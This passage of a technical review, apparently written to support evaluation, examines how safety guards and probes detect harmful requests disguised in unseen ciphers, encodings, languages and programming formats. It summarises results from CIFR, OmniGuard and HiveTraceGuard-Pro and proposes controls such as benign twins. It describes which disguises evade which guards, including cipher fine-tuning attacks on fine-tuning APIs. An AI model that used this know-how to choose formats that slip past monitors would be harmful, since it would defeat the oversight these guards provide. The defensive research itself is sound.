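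The bound covers only rules that consistently favour longer or shorter prompts. A rule that could treat every length differently would fit 200 prompts almost perfectly, so it would not be a useful comparison. The bound also excludes other surface features, such as the number of digits or question marks. A tester who writes new prompts can avoid much of the length problem by making each twin about as long as its harmful partner, measured in tokens after conversion.

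### Training with the same formats on both labels

These controls show whether a guard reacts to the look of a format. The developer can make that reaction less likely by converting harmful and harmless training examples at the same rate. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of harm in a format = overall odds of harm × (share of harmful examples in that format ÷ share of harmless examples in that format)

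Suppose 20% of the harmful training examples and 5% of the harmless ones are in Base64. An example's being in Base64 then multiplies the odds that it is harmful by four, so the guard can improve its training score by treating any Base64 as suspicious, even though some harmless examples use it too. If both shares are 20%, the format alone gives the guard no information about the label.

*HaloGuard 1.0* follows this principle with its paired examples and keeps all versions of a pair on the same side of the train-test split. But it reports results by benchmark and language group, not by format, so it does not show whether the guard wrongly flags harmless Base64 or how well it detects harm in formats absent from its training data. The weights are public, so someone else could test this.

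After an early version came to treat non-Latin scripts as suspicious, the developers put harmless translations into the data as well. The smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 22.1% in English. The developers blame thin coverage of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests in the Indic data. An excess of harmful examples doesn't explain the gap, since they made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 45.4% of the English data. Including a format in both harmful and harmless examples discourages the guard from treating the format itself as a sign of harm, but the guard still needs enough examples to learn to tell the two apart.

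*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* shows that a corpus can include disguised text under both the harmful and harmless labels and still be unbalanced. Its augmented requests, which include synthetic attacks as well as disguised text, contain about 0.81 harmful examples for every harmless one, close to the 0.72 for all requests. Its augmented replies contain 1.68, compared with 0.70 for all replies, so the odds of a harmful label are about 2.4 times as high among augmented replies. The developers tested disguises only on requests, so it is unclear whether this imbalance made the guard more likely to flag disguised replies.

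Unlike *HaloGuard 1.0*, the report on HiveTraceGuard-Pro gives both recall and the false-positive rate for each disguise it tests. Putting requests in capital letters, which the augmentation did not include, left recall at 93.0% but raised the false-positive rate from 5.3% to 17.3%. The report also describes seven changes to the data or the training objective. Repeatedly, these changes either caught more disguised harmful requests but flagged more disguised harmless ones, or did the reverse. If the report had given only recall, some of them would have looked like plain improvements.

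### Transfer gap and transfer ratio

Two measures compare held-out formats with training formats. For a held-out format *f*:

- transfer gap(*f*) = recall on training formats − recall on *f*
- transfer ratio(*f*) = recall gained on *f* after augmentation ÷ recall gained on training formats after augmentation

The transfer gap describes one guard at one threshold, while the transfer ratio compares the guard before and after augmentation. In the invented example below, a developer augments the training data with Python only, then tests the guard on 200 harmful prompts and 200 benign twins in each format.

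| Format | Recall before → after | Gain | Transfer gap after | Transfer ratio | False-positive rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python (trained) | 40% → 92% | 52 points | n/a | n/a | 3% → 3% |
| Rust | 35% → 68% | 33 points | 24 points | 0.63 | 3% → 4% |
| SQL | 30% → 52% | 22 points | 40 points | 0.42 | 2% → 4% |
| New cipher | 2% → 6% | 4 points | 86 points | 0.08 | 1% → 5% |

For every ten points gained on Python, the guard gained about six on Rust, four on SQL and less than one on the cipher. False positives on Rust and SQL barely rose, so most of the improvement there came from catching more of the harmful requests.

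Either measure can mislead on its own. The transfer gap for Rust grew from 5 points before augmentation to 24 points afterwards because recall on Python improved more, even though the guard now catches nearly twice as many harmful Rust prompts. The transfer ratio doesn't measure how good the guard is overall, so a guard whose recall rises from 2% to 4% on both Python and Rust has a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio also becomes unstable when recall on the training formats was already too high to increase much. Both measures should therefore appear beside the recall figures they come from.

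On the cipher, the number of harmful prompts flagged rose from 4 to 12, and the number of harmless prompts flagged rose from 2 to 10. The harm gap is 1 point both before and after. The guard now flags cipher text slightly more often but is no better at telling which messages are harmful, so the ratio of 0.08 is not evidence of transfer.

Counts this small also need an interval that works near zero. For *x* flagged prompts out of *n*, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

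(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2% for 12 of 200 and from 2.7% to 9.0% for the 10 of 200 harmless prompts, so the two rates are practically indistinguishable. The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when a guard flags nothing, because it gives 0% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval for 0 of 200 extends to 1.9%.

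The transfer ratios are less precise than they look, because each combines four measured rates. If all the counts were independent, the 95% ranges would be roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for Rust and 0.23 to 0.61 for SQL, so this test would not show that the guard transfers better to Rust than to SQL. But the counts are related, because both guards see the same requests in every format. The tester can account for this by repeatedly resampling the requests with replacement, keeping all versions of each request together, and recalculating the ratios each time.

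### What three held-out formats can show

Mean recall across the three held-out formats in the example is 42%. Pooling their 600 harmful prompts gives an interval of about 38% to 46%. That interval applies only to Rust, SQL and this particular cipher, so it does not predict recall on a fourth format.

For that purpose, the sample is three formats, with recall of 68%, 52% and 6%. If they were a random sample from a larger population of formats, the 95% margin around their mean would be about 80 percentage points either way, which covers every possible value. Adding more prompts per format would hardly narrow the margin, as with the eleven attack methods that Qian and colleagues studied. Even with twelve formats that varied as much, the margin would be about 20 points. Testers do not choose formats at random, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

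The mean also depends on which formats the tester includes. Adding two more ciphers with 6% recall would lower it from 42% to 28% without any change to the guard. Results for real guards vary just as widely across formats. Based on the block rates that Zhang and colleagues list, Llama Guard 3 caught an average of 68% of harmful prompts across five disguises that alter or add characters, but less than 1% across twelve ciphers and encodings. Its average over all 19 disguises is 21%, which is far from the average for either group.

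Testers should report the guard's score on its worst format as well as the mean, because people trying to evade a guard can choose their format. In the example, someone who tries all three formats will soon find that the cipher gets past the guard 94% of the time, and the guard's better performance on Rust does not stop them. The worst format should be chosen from those the guarded model can read. With many formats and few prompts, the lowest score will be partly due to chance, so testing that format again with new requests gives a fairer estimate.

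## Results on unseen ciphers and text encodings

Detectors have caught anywhere from almost none to more than 99% of harmful requests written in ciphers absent from the detectors' training. The highest scores come from a classifier that uses the internal state of a model that can already use the cipher. The test behind those scores included no harmless text in the same ciphers.

### The CIFR benchmark

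Several AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer can misuse this service to get a model that answers harmful requests in a cipher the provider's filters cannot read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark that tests whether a provider can catch these requests without hindering legitimate customers. The benchmark includes seven copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to use one cipher. Other copies serve ordinary purposes, such as following instructions or answering questions about proteins.

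The detector that Youstra and colleagues propose is a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). The probe takes the activations *h*(*x*) at the last token of a prompt *x*, in layer 32 of the model's 80, and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of harm. In the usual form of such a probe,

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*)

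where training sets *w* and *b*, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. One set of weights serves every copy of the model. The researchers trained the probe on ordinary copies and on copies that knew four of the ciphers, and kept the other three ciphers for testing.

The table compares the percentage of harmful requests caught by the probe with the percentages caught by a version of Claude Sonnet acting as a monitor, the fine-tuned model judging its own input, and OpenAI's moderation service, a standard content filter.

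| Cipher | Use | Probe | Claude | Self-judging model | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (letters as number codes) | Training | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Walnut50 (random letter substitution) | Training | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Walnut51 (same method, another key) | Training | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 0 |
| StartSpeak (message hidden in verse) | Training | 100 | 45.8 | 87.4 | 0 |
| Walnut52 (new key) | Held out | 96.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 0 |
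| EndSpeak (variant of StartSpeak) | Held out | 99.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 0.2 |
| Keyed Polybius (letter substitution) | Held out | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 | 0 |

The test has several strengths. Its harmful requests do not appear in the probe's training data, and each cipher has its own copy of the model, so the probe also had to work on copies it was not trained on. Youstra and colleagues dropped two harder ciphers because the models could not produce harmful answers in them, which limits the benchmark to ciphers that pose a risk.

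The held-out ciphers are less novel than they are labeled. Youstra and colleagues count Keyed Polybius as a new family, but they also describe it as "another simple substitution cipher". It replaces each letter with its position in a grid, and three of the four training ciphers also replace characters one at a time. EndSpeak also has a close relative in training. The benchmark therefore tests a new key and new members of known families, but no cipher that works on a principle absent from training.

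Differences of a point or two between ciphers also mean little, because the appendix and the main results disagree. The probe's lowest recall on any cipher is 96.8% in the main results, but an appendix chart gives 98.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 91.3% at 0.8. The gap is much larger for the self-judging model, whose lowest recall is 87.4% in the main results and 31.6% in the chart.

### The monitored models could already read the ciphers

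The probe had a large advantage over an ordinary guard because it read the activations of models that had already learned the cipher.

Smaller models learned the cipher less well. Youstra and colleagues taught Walnut52 to four models, then tested them on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, written in the cipher. Llama 3.1 70B answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.8% in plain text. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.4% to 24%, about the same as guessing among four options. Llama Guard 3 also has 8 billion parameters, so a guard of that size might not learn to read such a cipher even if trained on it.

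CIFR therefore tests whether a classifier can detect signs of harm in the activations of a model that can decode the request. A good result is useful to a provider with access to those activations, but it does not show whether a separate guard trained on some ciphers would learn to decode others.

### What the probe may have detected

The probe may have responded to something other than harm, even inside a model that reads the cipher. Youstra and colleagues leave the harmless use of a cipher model "undefined", so their benchmark has no harmless ciphered prompts. Their training algorithm takes harmful prompts only from cipher models and harmless prompts only from ordinary models.

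| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | In training and test | In the test, probably also in training |
| Ciphers | In neither | In training and test |

Every ciphered prompt was harmful, because the data included no harmless examples in any cipher. The probe could therefore learn to flag any prompt that is harmful or in a cipher without losing accuracy in training or testing. It could also detect traces of fine-tuning, because every ciphered prompt was run through a model that had learned a cipher, while every harmless prompt was run through one that had not.

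Flagging all ciphered text may be acceptable to a provider, since few legitimate customers need a secret cipher. But if the probe does this, the 99.5% on Keyed Polybius shows only that it recognises ciphering. Detecting letter ciphers does not require a large model. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes a filter that takes little compute and flags encoded prompts whatever their content. It uses only the average number of characters per token, which tends to fall when the tokenizer splits unusual text into short fragments.

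Claude's results look much like those of a monitor that reacts to ciphering. It was instructed to watch for encoded content and to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and its instructions included an enciphered example with the verdict "unsafe". Claude caught every request in the five ciphers that turn text into obvious gibberish or numbers, but 45.8% and 80.7% in the two that hide a message in normal-looking verse. The self-judging model had similar instructions and showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Youstra and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions favoured the two monitors.

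The probe also catches harmful requests written in plain language. On six of the seven ordinary datasets, OpenAI's moderation service classified only 66% to 79% of prompts correctly. Its false-positive rate in the appendix chart is 0.2%, so most of its errors must have been plain harmful requests that it missed. The probe classified at least 99.6% of prompts correctly on the same datasets, so it must have caught nearly all of those requests.

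The probe accepted protein sequences, which look nothing like English, and caught EndSpeak, which consists of ordinary words, so it does more than flag odd-looking text. But it could have learned both cases from their appearance, because the training data labeled protein text as harmless and StartSpeak's short lines of verse as harmful.

Two further experiments do not settle whether the probe detects harm. In one, Youstra and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that the probe used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated the process. About 100 successive probes separated the two classes almost perfectly. They conclude that the model represents harm in many directions. But ciphered text and plain text from differently trained models would also differ in many ways, so the probes may have detected those differences instead.

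In the other experiment, they pushed the model's activations along these directions and watched its replies to a plain harmful request. If a direction represented harm, pushing forward and backward along it should have opposite effects. In the published examples for the first direction, the model's refusal survived weak pushes, but strong pushes either way weakened it. That could simply mean that a large disturbance disrupts refusals.

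The low false-positive rate also needs qualifying, because few of the harmless prompts would sound dangerous. The probe flagged 0.5% of them at a threshold of 0.5, but the harmless set was mostly general instructions, exam questions and questions about proteins. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. The same study does support one part of the CIFR result. Probes trained on a base model ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well on two fine-tuned successors, so a probe can plausibly work across copies of a model.

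Sending harmless requests in Walnut52, EndSpeak and Keyed Polybius to the models that know those ciphers would show which explanation is right. If the probe flagged nearly all of these requests, it would be detecting the cipher, whereas if it flagged few of them and still caught the harmful ones, it would be responding to their content. The harmless requests should be closely matched to the harmful ones because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a probe trained on encoded text can succeed by using any feature that distinguishes the two sets.

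### A test with twenty ciphers

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained and tested their detector, OmniGuard, on many more ciphers. It is also a small classifier on the activations of a large model, Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike the models in CIFR, Llama had no special training in the ciphers.

They began with 2,800 labelled English requests, half of them harmful, and converted each one into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers and encodings, including Caesar shifts, Base64 and hexadecimal. They trained on 37 of the resulting 73 "languages". Every training cipher therefore included both harmful and harmless requests, which was not the case in CIFR.

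To choose which layer to read, Verma and colleagues measured how similarly the model represents a sentence and its translation:

*U* = average similarity of translation pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

A high *U* means that the model's representations of sentences depend more on meaning than on language. *U* peaked at layer 57 for natural languages. It was much lower for ciphers, which suggests that the model often failed to recover their meaning.

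OmniGuard was also less accurate on ciphers, averaging 73.1% over the 20 ciphers compared with 86.2% over the natural languages. The cipher average includes both trained and held-out ciphers. Over all languages and ciphers absent from training, accuracy averaged 81.9%. The overall average was 84.9%, so if every language and cipher counts equally, accuracy on the trained ones was about 88%, roughly six points higher.

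The averages flatter any detector that flags too much. Five of the seven test sets behind the 81.9% contain only harmful requests, and the other two are about half harmless. A guard that flagged everything would average about 86% and beat OmniGuard. The two mixed sets are more informative. On a balanced set, accuracy converts directly to the harm gap:

harm gap = 2 × accuracy − 1

OmniGuard distinguished harmful from harmless text in languages it had not trained on, with accuracies of 72.8% and 71.4%, which give harm gaps of about 46 and 43 points. Natural languages may account for most of this performance.

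Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned PolyGuard, a conventional guard built on a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same 37 languages. It averaged 75.1% on unseen languages, lower than OmniGuard. But PolyGuard was slightly more accurate on the two mixed sets, at 74.1% and 72.3%. OmniGuard's lead came entirely from the sets with no harmless requests.

OmniGuard generally detected harm better in languages that the underlying model could read better, as estimated from how well the model classified the sentiment of translated sentences. In some languages, though, OmniGuard detected harm fairly well even when the model's sentiment answers were close to guesswork. The model may have understood more of these languages than its sentiment answers suggested. But a classifier that flagged text for its format rather than its content could also score high on text the model apparently cannot read, and the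 test sets cannot rule this out because they contain only harmful examples.

A version of OmniGuard for images caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests in pictures of text under each of four transformations, such as rotation and mirroring, but only 0.4% when the picture showed Base64. This version used the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model, which may not have been able to decode Base64 from an image.

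### Small changes to text in a compact guard

HiveTraceGuard-Pro is closer to the guards that most operators use, because it runs its own 0.6-billion-parameter model and reads only the text. Its developers tested it on five of the eight transformations used in training and on the three left out of training, with about 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests for each transformation.

| Transformation | In training? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harm gap |
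|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 4.1% | 5.3% | 91 points |
| Lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% | 92 points |
| Upper case | No | 7.0% | 17.3% | 76 points |
| Random upper and lower case | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% | 67 points |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% | 82 points |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% | 75 points |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% | 79 points |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% | 61 points |
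| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% | 59 points |

Recall averages 89% on the five training transformations and 86% on the three held-out ones. The small gap is weak evidence about transfer, because the held-out transformations include both the easiest and the hardest in the table. The easiest is lower case, which barely changes a text. The hardest is informal rewriting, which changes the words themselves and resembles none of the eight training transformations.

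The developers also used this test set to make decisions during development, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

The keyboard-layout results come closer to a test on an unseen cipher. Typing Russian with the keyboard set to English replaces each letter with the character on the same key, which is in effect a fixed substitution cipher. In an early build, the training and test versions of this transformation handled a few letters differently, and the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the developers aligned the two versions and rebalanced the transformed examples, the released guard missed 12.5%.

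The mismatch probably explains part of the early failure, but the developers acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison. Other parts of the guard had also changed. The early build's false-positive rate on this transformation is missing, so some of the improvement could come from the guard flagging such text more readily.

Another experiment removed the keyboard-layout examples from training but kept other transformations. The guard then missed 62.6% of harmful requests in that format, up from 35.7%. The developers conclude that it did not generalise to the unseen mapping. The experiment held out only one format, but like the mismatch result, it suggests that a small guard may learn a particular substitution without learning to undo substitutions in general.

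### The trade between missed harm and over-blocking

The aligned guard that preceded the released version missed 6.1% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout and flagged 35.8% of harmless ones. Rebalancing the training data for the released version reduced the share of harmless requests flagged to 26.2% but raised the share of harmful requests missed to 12.5%. The harm gap rose only from 58 to 61 points, which could be chance.

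Trade-offs between missed harmful requests and false alarms are likely whenever a transformation makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. The scores of the two groups then overlap, so anything that raises scores for that format has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Both error rates improve only if the guard learns to separate the groups better, for instance by recovering more of the words.

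A later round of training to reduce over-blocking cut false positives from 26.2% to 22.2% on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, and from 61% to 20% on the harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench. However, the guard also missed more disguised harmful requests, 11.6% compared with 9.7% before. The developers rejected the new version because their rules did not allow a significant loss on any main measure. An operator with many users asking harmless questions on sensitive subjects might have preferred it.

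They also considered training the small guard on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model. On a sample of requests in the wrong keyboard layout, the larger model flagged 82.7% of the harmless ones and the small guard flagged 25.3%, so the larger model's labels would probably have made over-blocking worse. Removing transformed replies from the training data, and keeping only transformed requests, increased false positives on seven of eight transformations without improving recall.

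None of the changes improved both error rates on disguised text. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot show whether the limit is the data or the model's size.

### Why near-perfect and near-zero results can both be right

OpenAI's moderation service caught 0% of the harmful requests written in the Keyed Polybius cipher, and the CIFR probe caught 99.5%. The service received only the ciphertext, while the probe used the activations of a model that had learned the cipher. The probe had also been trained on other ciphers in which every example was harmful. Because these conditions all differed at once, the comparison cannot show how much each one mattered.

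The service's score also does not show that format augmentation fails, since nothing suggests that OpenAI trained the service on these ciphers. The same applies to the block rates of 2% or less for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on genuine ciphers. Those rates are for the guards as released, and augmentation might or might not raise them.

Other evidence also supports the view that the guarded model's activations contain information a separate guard lacks. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a method that monitors a model's activations as the model writes its reply, and that needs no training on ciphers. Across four models, it reduced the average success rate of cipher attacks to about 14%, while Llama Guard 3 did badly on the same kind of attack. The proposed explanation is that a model must work out what a request means to answer it, and its activations then reflect that meaning. A separate guard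 has to decode the prompt itself, unless another component does so first, as in *DecipherGuard* (2025).

A simple model shows how reading ability and reactions to format combine. Suppose a detector recovers the meaning of a share *r* of the texts in some cipher. Among those, it flags a share *d* of the harmful texts and a share *e* of the harmless ones. It flags a share *f* of the texts it cannot read, whatever they say. Then

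recall = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

false-positive rate = *r* × *e* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

A detector with *d* = 90%, *e* = 5% and *f* = 0 has a recall of 1.8% if it can read 2% of the texts and 90% if it can read all of them, even though it judges what it reads equally well in both cases. But a detector that can't read any of the texts and flags 99% of unreadable text has a recall of 99%.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the reaction to format:

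harm gap = *r* × (*d* − *e*)

The harm gap is 1.7 points for the detector that reads 2% of the texts, 85 points for the one that reads them all, and zero for the one that reads none. The calculation assumes that harmless texts are as easy to read as harmful ones and are flagged equally often when the detector can't read them, which is another reason to use benign twins. For the CIFR probe, only the first equation has a measured value, so its harm gap on ciphered text could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100 points.

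## Results on unseen programming languages, query languages and markup

No one seems to have published a test of whether a guard trained on harmful requests in one programming language catches them in other programming languages, SQL or LaTeX. This statement is based on only one arXiv query, which named SQL, Rust and LaTeX and was limited to papers from January 2025 onward. It returned nine papers, and none of their titles or excerpts described such a test. A differently worded query or a search beyond arXiv might find one. The closest guard test, by Verma and colleagues, held out natural languages and ciphers but included no programming languages.

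The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from language models that learned to refuse malicious requests, from classifiers that look for vulnerable or machine-written code, and from tools that help models write secure code. The classifiers provide the most useful evidence because they show how a detector can fail on a new language.

### What could carry over from one notation to another

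Transfer between general-purpose programming languages should be the easiest case, unless unfamiliar syntax makes words harder for the guard to interpret. Ordinary words stay readable in names, comments and strings, so the words a guard learned to detect in Python will also appear in Rust. The syntax around them changes, but it rarely determines whether a request is harmful.

SQL keeps ordinary words too, but it spreads the meaning over tables, columns and conditions. In a query for bread recipes without nuts, "nuts" might be a value in one column, and an operator elsewhere in the statement might express "without". A query for recipes *with* nuts would use nearly the same words, so a guard that reacts to single words would have difficulty telling the two apart. Benign twins pose the same difficulty because they keep most of the risky vocabulary.

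A LaTeX document can contain whole English sentences between its formatting commands, or formal notation whose symbols stand for things and relations the author has defined. A guard needs little more than plain-language training to read the sentences, but to read the notation it has to connect each symbol with its definition. Testers should report how much of their LaTeX is prose, because readers may otherwise take a high score on prose as evidence that the guard can read notation.

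An invented notation gets its meaning entirely from definitions in the prompt. These definitions are probably in plain language, so a guard may flag a prompt because of them alone. The harmless requests in the test therefore need the same definitions.

### A word-only control

If a guard trained on Python also catches harmful requests in Rust, it may understand them, or it may only be spotting familiar words. A simple classifier that sees nothing but the words can show how far word spotting would get. The tester builds it in four steps:

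1. Extract the ordinary words from each converted request. Split names at underscores and capital letters, keep the words in comments and quoted strings, and drop keywords, punctuation and numbers.
2. Train the classifier on the word lists from the guard's training formats, with the same labels.
3. Set its threshold on the training formats, by the same rule as the guard's.
4. Run it on the held-out formats and compare its harm gap with the guard's.

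A logistic regression that ignores word order is enough. It computes

score = *b* + sum over words *w* of (*β*<sub>w</sub> × *n*<sub>w</sub>)

where *n*<sub>w</sub> is the number of times the word occurs, and training sets *b* and the weights *β*<sub>w</sub>. The quantity of interest is

excess(*f*) = guard's harm gap on *f* − word-only harm gap on *f*

The table continues the earlier invented example of a guard augmented with Python only. The word-only results are also invented. Each test again has 200 harmful requests and 200 benign twins.

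| Held-out format | Guard: harmful / twins flagged | Word-only: harmful / twins flagged | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 68% / 4% | 46% / 4% | 22 points |
| SQL | 52% / 4% | 44% / 4% | 8 points |

Spotting words could account for 42 of the guard's 64 points on Rust and 40 of its 48 on SQL, which leaves 22 and 8 points. If the counts are independent, the margin of error on each remainder is about ten points either way. So the guard probably does more than spot words on Rust, but the 8 points on SQL could be chance.

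The control shows that spotting words would be enough to produce much of the guard's score, but not that the guard works this way. It can also underestimate how much word spotting contributes, because a guard can recognize synonyms that were missing from the simple classifier's training data. A tester can account for this by giving the guard the extracted words in random order. If the guard separates harmful requests from their twins as well as it does with the full code, the syntax does not help it tell them apart.

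How a guard catches harmful Rust matters when someone uses its Rust score to predict results on a notation with few ordinary words, though it may not matter to an operator who only needs harmful Rust caught. The word-only classifier has almost no words to use on such a notation, so a guard that shows a clear harm gap there must be using something else. If the tester has also ruled out length and other surface features, the gap is good evidence that the guard can read the notation.

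### Safety training from text to code

The closest evidence on this subject is about models' own refusals. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models on attacks that had succeeded, hoping to train away the harmful behaviour. They report, without giving numbers, that this "did not reliably generalize well", for example from text to code, and that such limitations led them to develop guards instead. *CodeAttack*, a 2024 study, had already found that models' safety training carried over poorly to code, and even less well to less common programming languages.

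Both findings are about training a model to refuse while it still has to do its other tasks. A guard has only one task, so it might generalise better. Still, the failure of refusal training to generalise from text to code is a reason to test a guard on code even if it does well on plain language.

Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result on a different kind of transfer in *MoCHA*. They fine-tuned nine open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to refuse requests for malicious software. The training set has 10,084 examples, including conversations that split a malicious task into innocent-looking steps. They measured how often the models refused requests from four outside datasets. The averages below cover all nine models.

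| Outside dataset | Refused before | Refused after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 30% | 52% | 22 points |
| Malicious GPT | 59% | 84% | 25 points |
| AdvBench | 98% | 100% | 2 points |
| HarmBench | 78% | 91% | 13 points |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 32.4 points on Malicious GPT. That figure is too high for the nine models listed, apparently because the published averages divide the models' total by seven instead of nine. Across the four datasets, the average gain is about 15 points, not the reported 19.7.

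Zhou and colleagues also kept one category of malicious software out of training. Training raised the largest model's refusal rate on that category from 38% to 71%, about as large a gain as on the test of known categories, where the rate rose from 60% to 88.5%.

These are requests for code, written mostly in plain language, so the test changes the dataset and the topic but not the notation. The test also doesn't show how selective the models became, because its main measures are refusals of malicious requests and scores on standard programming problems. A model that had begun to refuse harmless questions about computer security could do well on both.

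### Vulnerability detectors on unseen languages

A vulnerability detector classifies code as safe or vulnerable. Like a guard, it may receive input in a language absent from its training. But the correct label depends on what the code does when it runs, while a guard's depends on what a request asks for, so structure probably matters more to the detector and ordinary words matter less.

In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, then tested it on 2,740 Java samples, 1,325 of them safe. The table shows how often the detector flagged vulnerable and safe samples as training increased.

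| Training on C and C++ | Vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 76.3% | 7 points | 0.65 |
| About 3,100 examples | 94.8% | 86.6% | 8 points | 0.69 |
| About 70,700 examples, one pass | 96.0% | 95.5% | under 1 point | 0.67 |
| About 70,700 examples, two passes | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.68 |

After two passes through the larger training set, the detector flagged every Java sample, but its F1 was higher than before any training because flagging every sample gives an F1 of 0.68 on this test. Someone who looked only at recall or F1 would have concluded that training on C and C++ helped with Java.

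Chen and colleagues think the detector memorised names and idioms that go with vulnerabilities in C and C++, then reacted to anything similar in Java. To test this, they gave the detector trained on 3,100 examples the Java code as syntax trees, which lay out a program's grammatical structure. The trees kept the names but arranged them in an unfamiliar way. The false-positive rate fell from 86.6% to 58.3%, and 427 of the 1,147 false alarms disappeared. Recall also fell, from 94.8% to 72.3%, so the gap between recall and the false-positive rate grew only from 8 to 14 points. Training on syntax trees from the start did not help, as the resulting detector flagged 99.5% of safe samples in tree form.

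Memorised cues may be only part of the explanation. For insecure cookies, a category with no examples in the training data, training on the smaller set raised recall from 8% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 0% to 81%. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowered the detector's overall threshold for calling code vulnerable. Their detector answers only yes or no, so these tests do not show whether a stricter threshold would have restored some of its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

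The detector was also poor at the start, at only 7 points, so its performance on Java had little room to fall. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, but that model flagged over 98% of safe Java samples both before and after training on C and C++ text. The study suggests that more training in one language can make a classifier flag more samples in another without making it better at telling the two classes apart.

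Other detectors have done better. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a model trained to reason about code before giving its verdict. It scored an F1 of 0.870 on Java, which its training did not include. It scored lower on Python (0.723) and C (0.737), so the Java test was probably easier or contained a larger share of vulnerable samples. A version without the reasoning training scored 0.727 on the same Java test, which suggests that reasoning helped, though F1 alone doesn't measure how many safe samples each version flagged.

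*Verify Before You Fix* (2026) compares detectors that use the structure of the code, its meaning as represented by a language model, or both. Detectors using both were 90% to 92% accurate when trained and tested on the same language. When trained on Java and tested on Python, detectors were 59% accurate with structure only, 72% with meaning only and 77% with both. Structure alone therefore did little better than a coin toss, although the paper credits it with most of the transfer. The word-only control is more important for guards as a result, since much of the "meaning" that transfers may come from readable names.

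### Detectors of machine-written code

In SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition, teams had to tell machine-written code from human-written code. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), one of the entries, the training set has 500,000 samples in Python, C++ and Java, about 457,000 of them in Python. The test set adds Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript.

In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, G, M and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, to detect machine-written code. It reached an F1 of 0.99 on training data but only 0.35 on unseen languages and domains. Like the vulnerability detector on Java, it failed mainly by flagging too many samples. It caught 88% of the machine-written samples, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were machine-written.

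Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a much smaller drop, from 0.993 on validation data to 0.845 on test data. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 0.789, compared with 0.305 for the competition's CodeBERT baseline. They sampled the training languages more evenly and trained for one pass at a low learning rate to avoid overfitting. They also used a different model and output format, so the results do not show how much each choice contributed to the gain.

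The first two test scores are not directly comparable. G and colleagues' recall and precision are possible only if less than a quarter of their test samples were machine-written, whereas Chauhan and Nur's rates for each class imply that about half of theirs were. Chauhan and Nur's rates also imply an accuracy of about 85%, but their paper reports 89%, so its test results should be treated with some caution.

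The drop is also not purely an effect of new languages. Chauhan and Nur report that about 42% of the test samples are in the three training languages and 25% are in named new languages. The remaining third mixes code with other text and has no identified language. The test also includes research and production code, whereas all the training samples solve algorithmic problems. A guard test could isolate the effect of language by converting the same requests into every language.

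*CoDet-M4* (2025) isolates the effect of language somewhat better. It tests detectors on 6,388 samples in C#, JavaScript, Go, Ruby and PHP, none of which appeared in training. UniXcoder, another model pretrained on code, reached an F1 of 0.89, and every detector except the baseline did worse on these languages than on its training languages. The paper attributes better results on Go and PHP to their resemblance to C++ and Python, and worse results on JavaScript to its flexible style, but does not test this explanation separately. If it is right, a guard trained on C++ should also do better on Go than on JavaScript.

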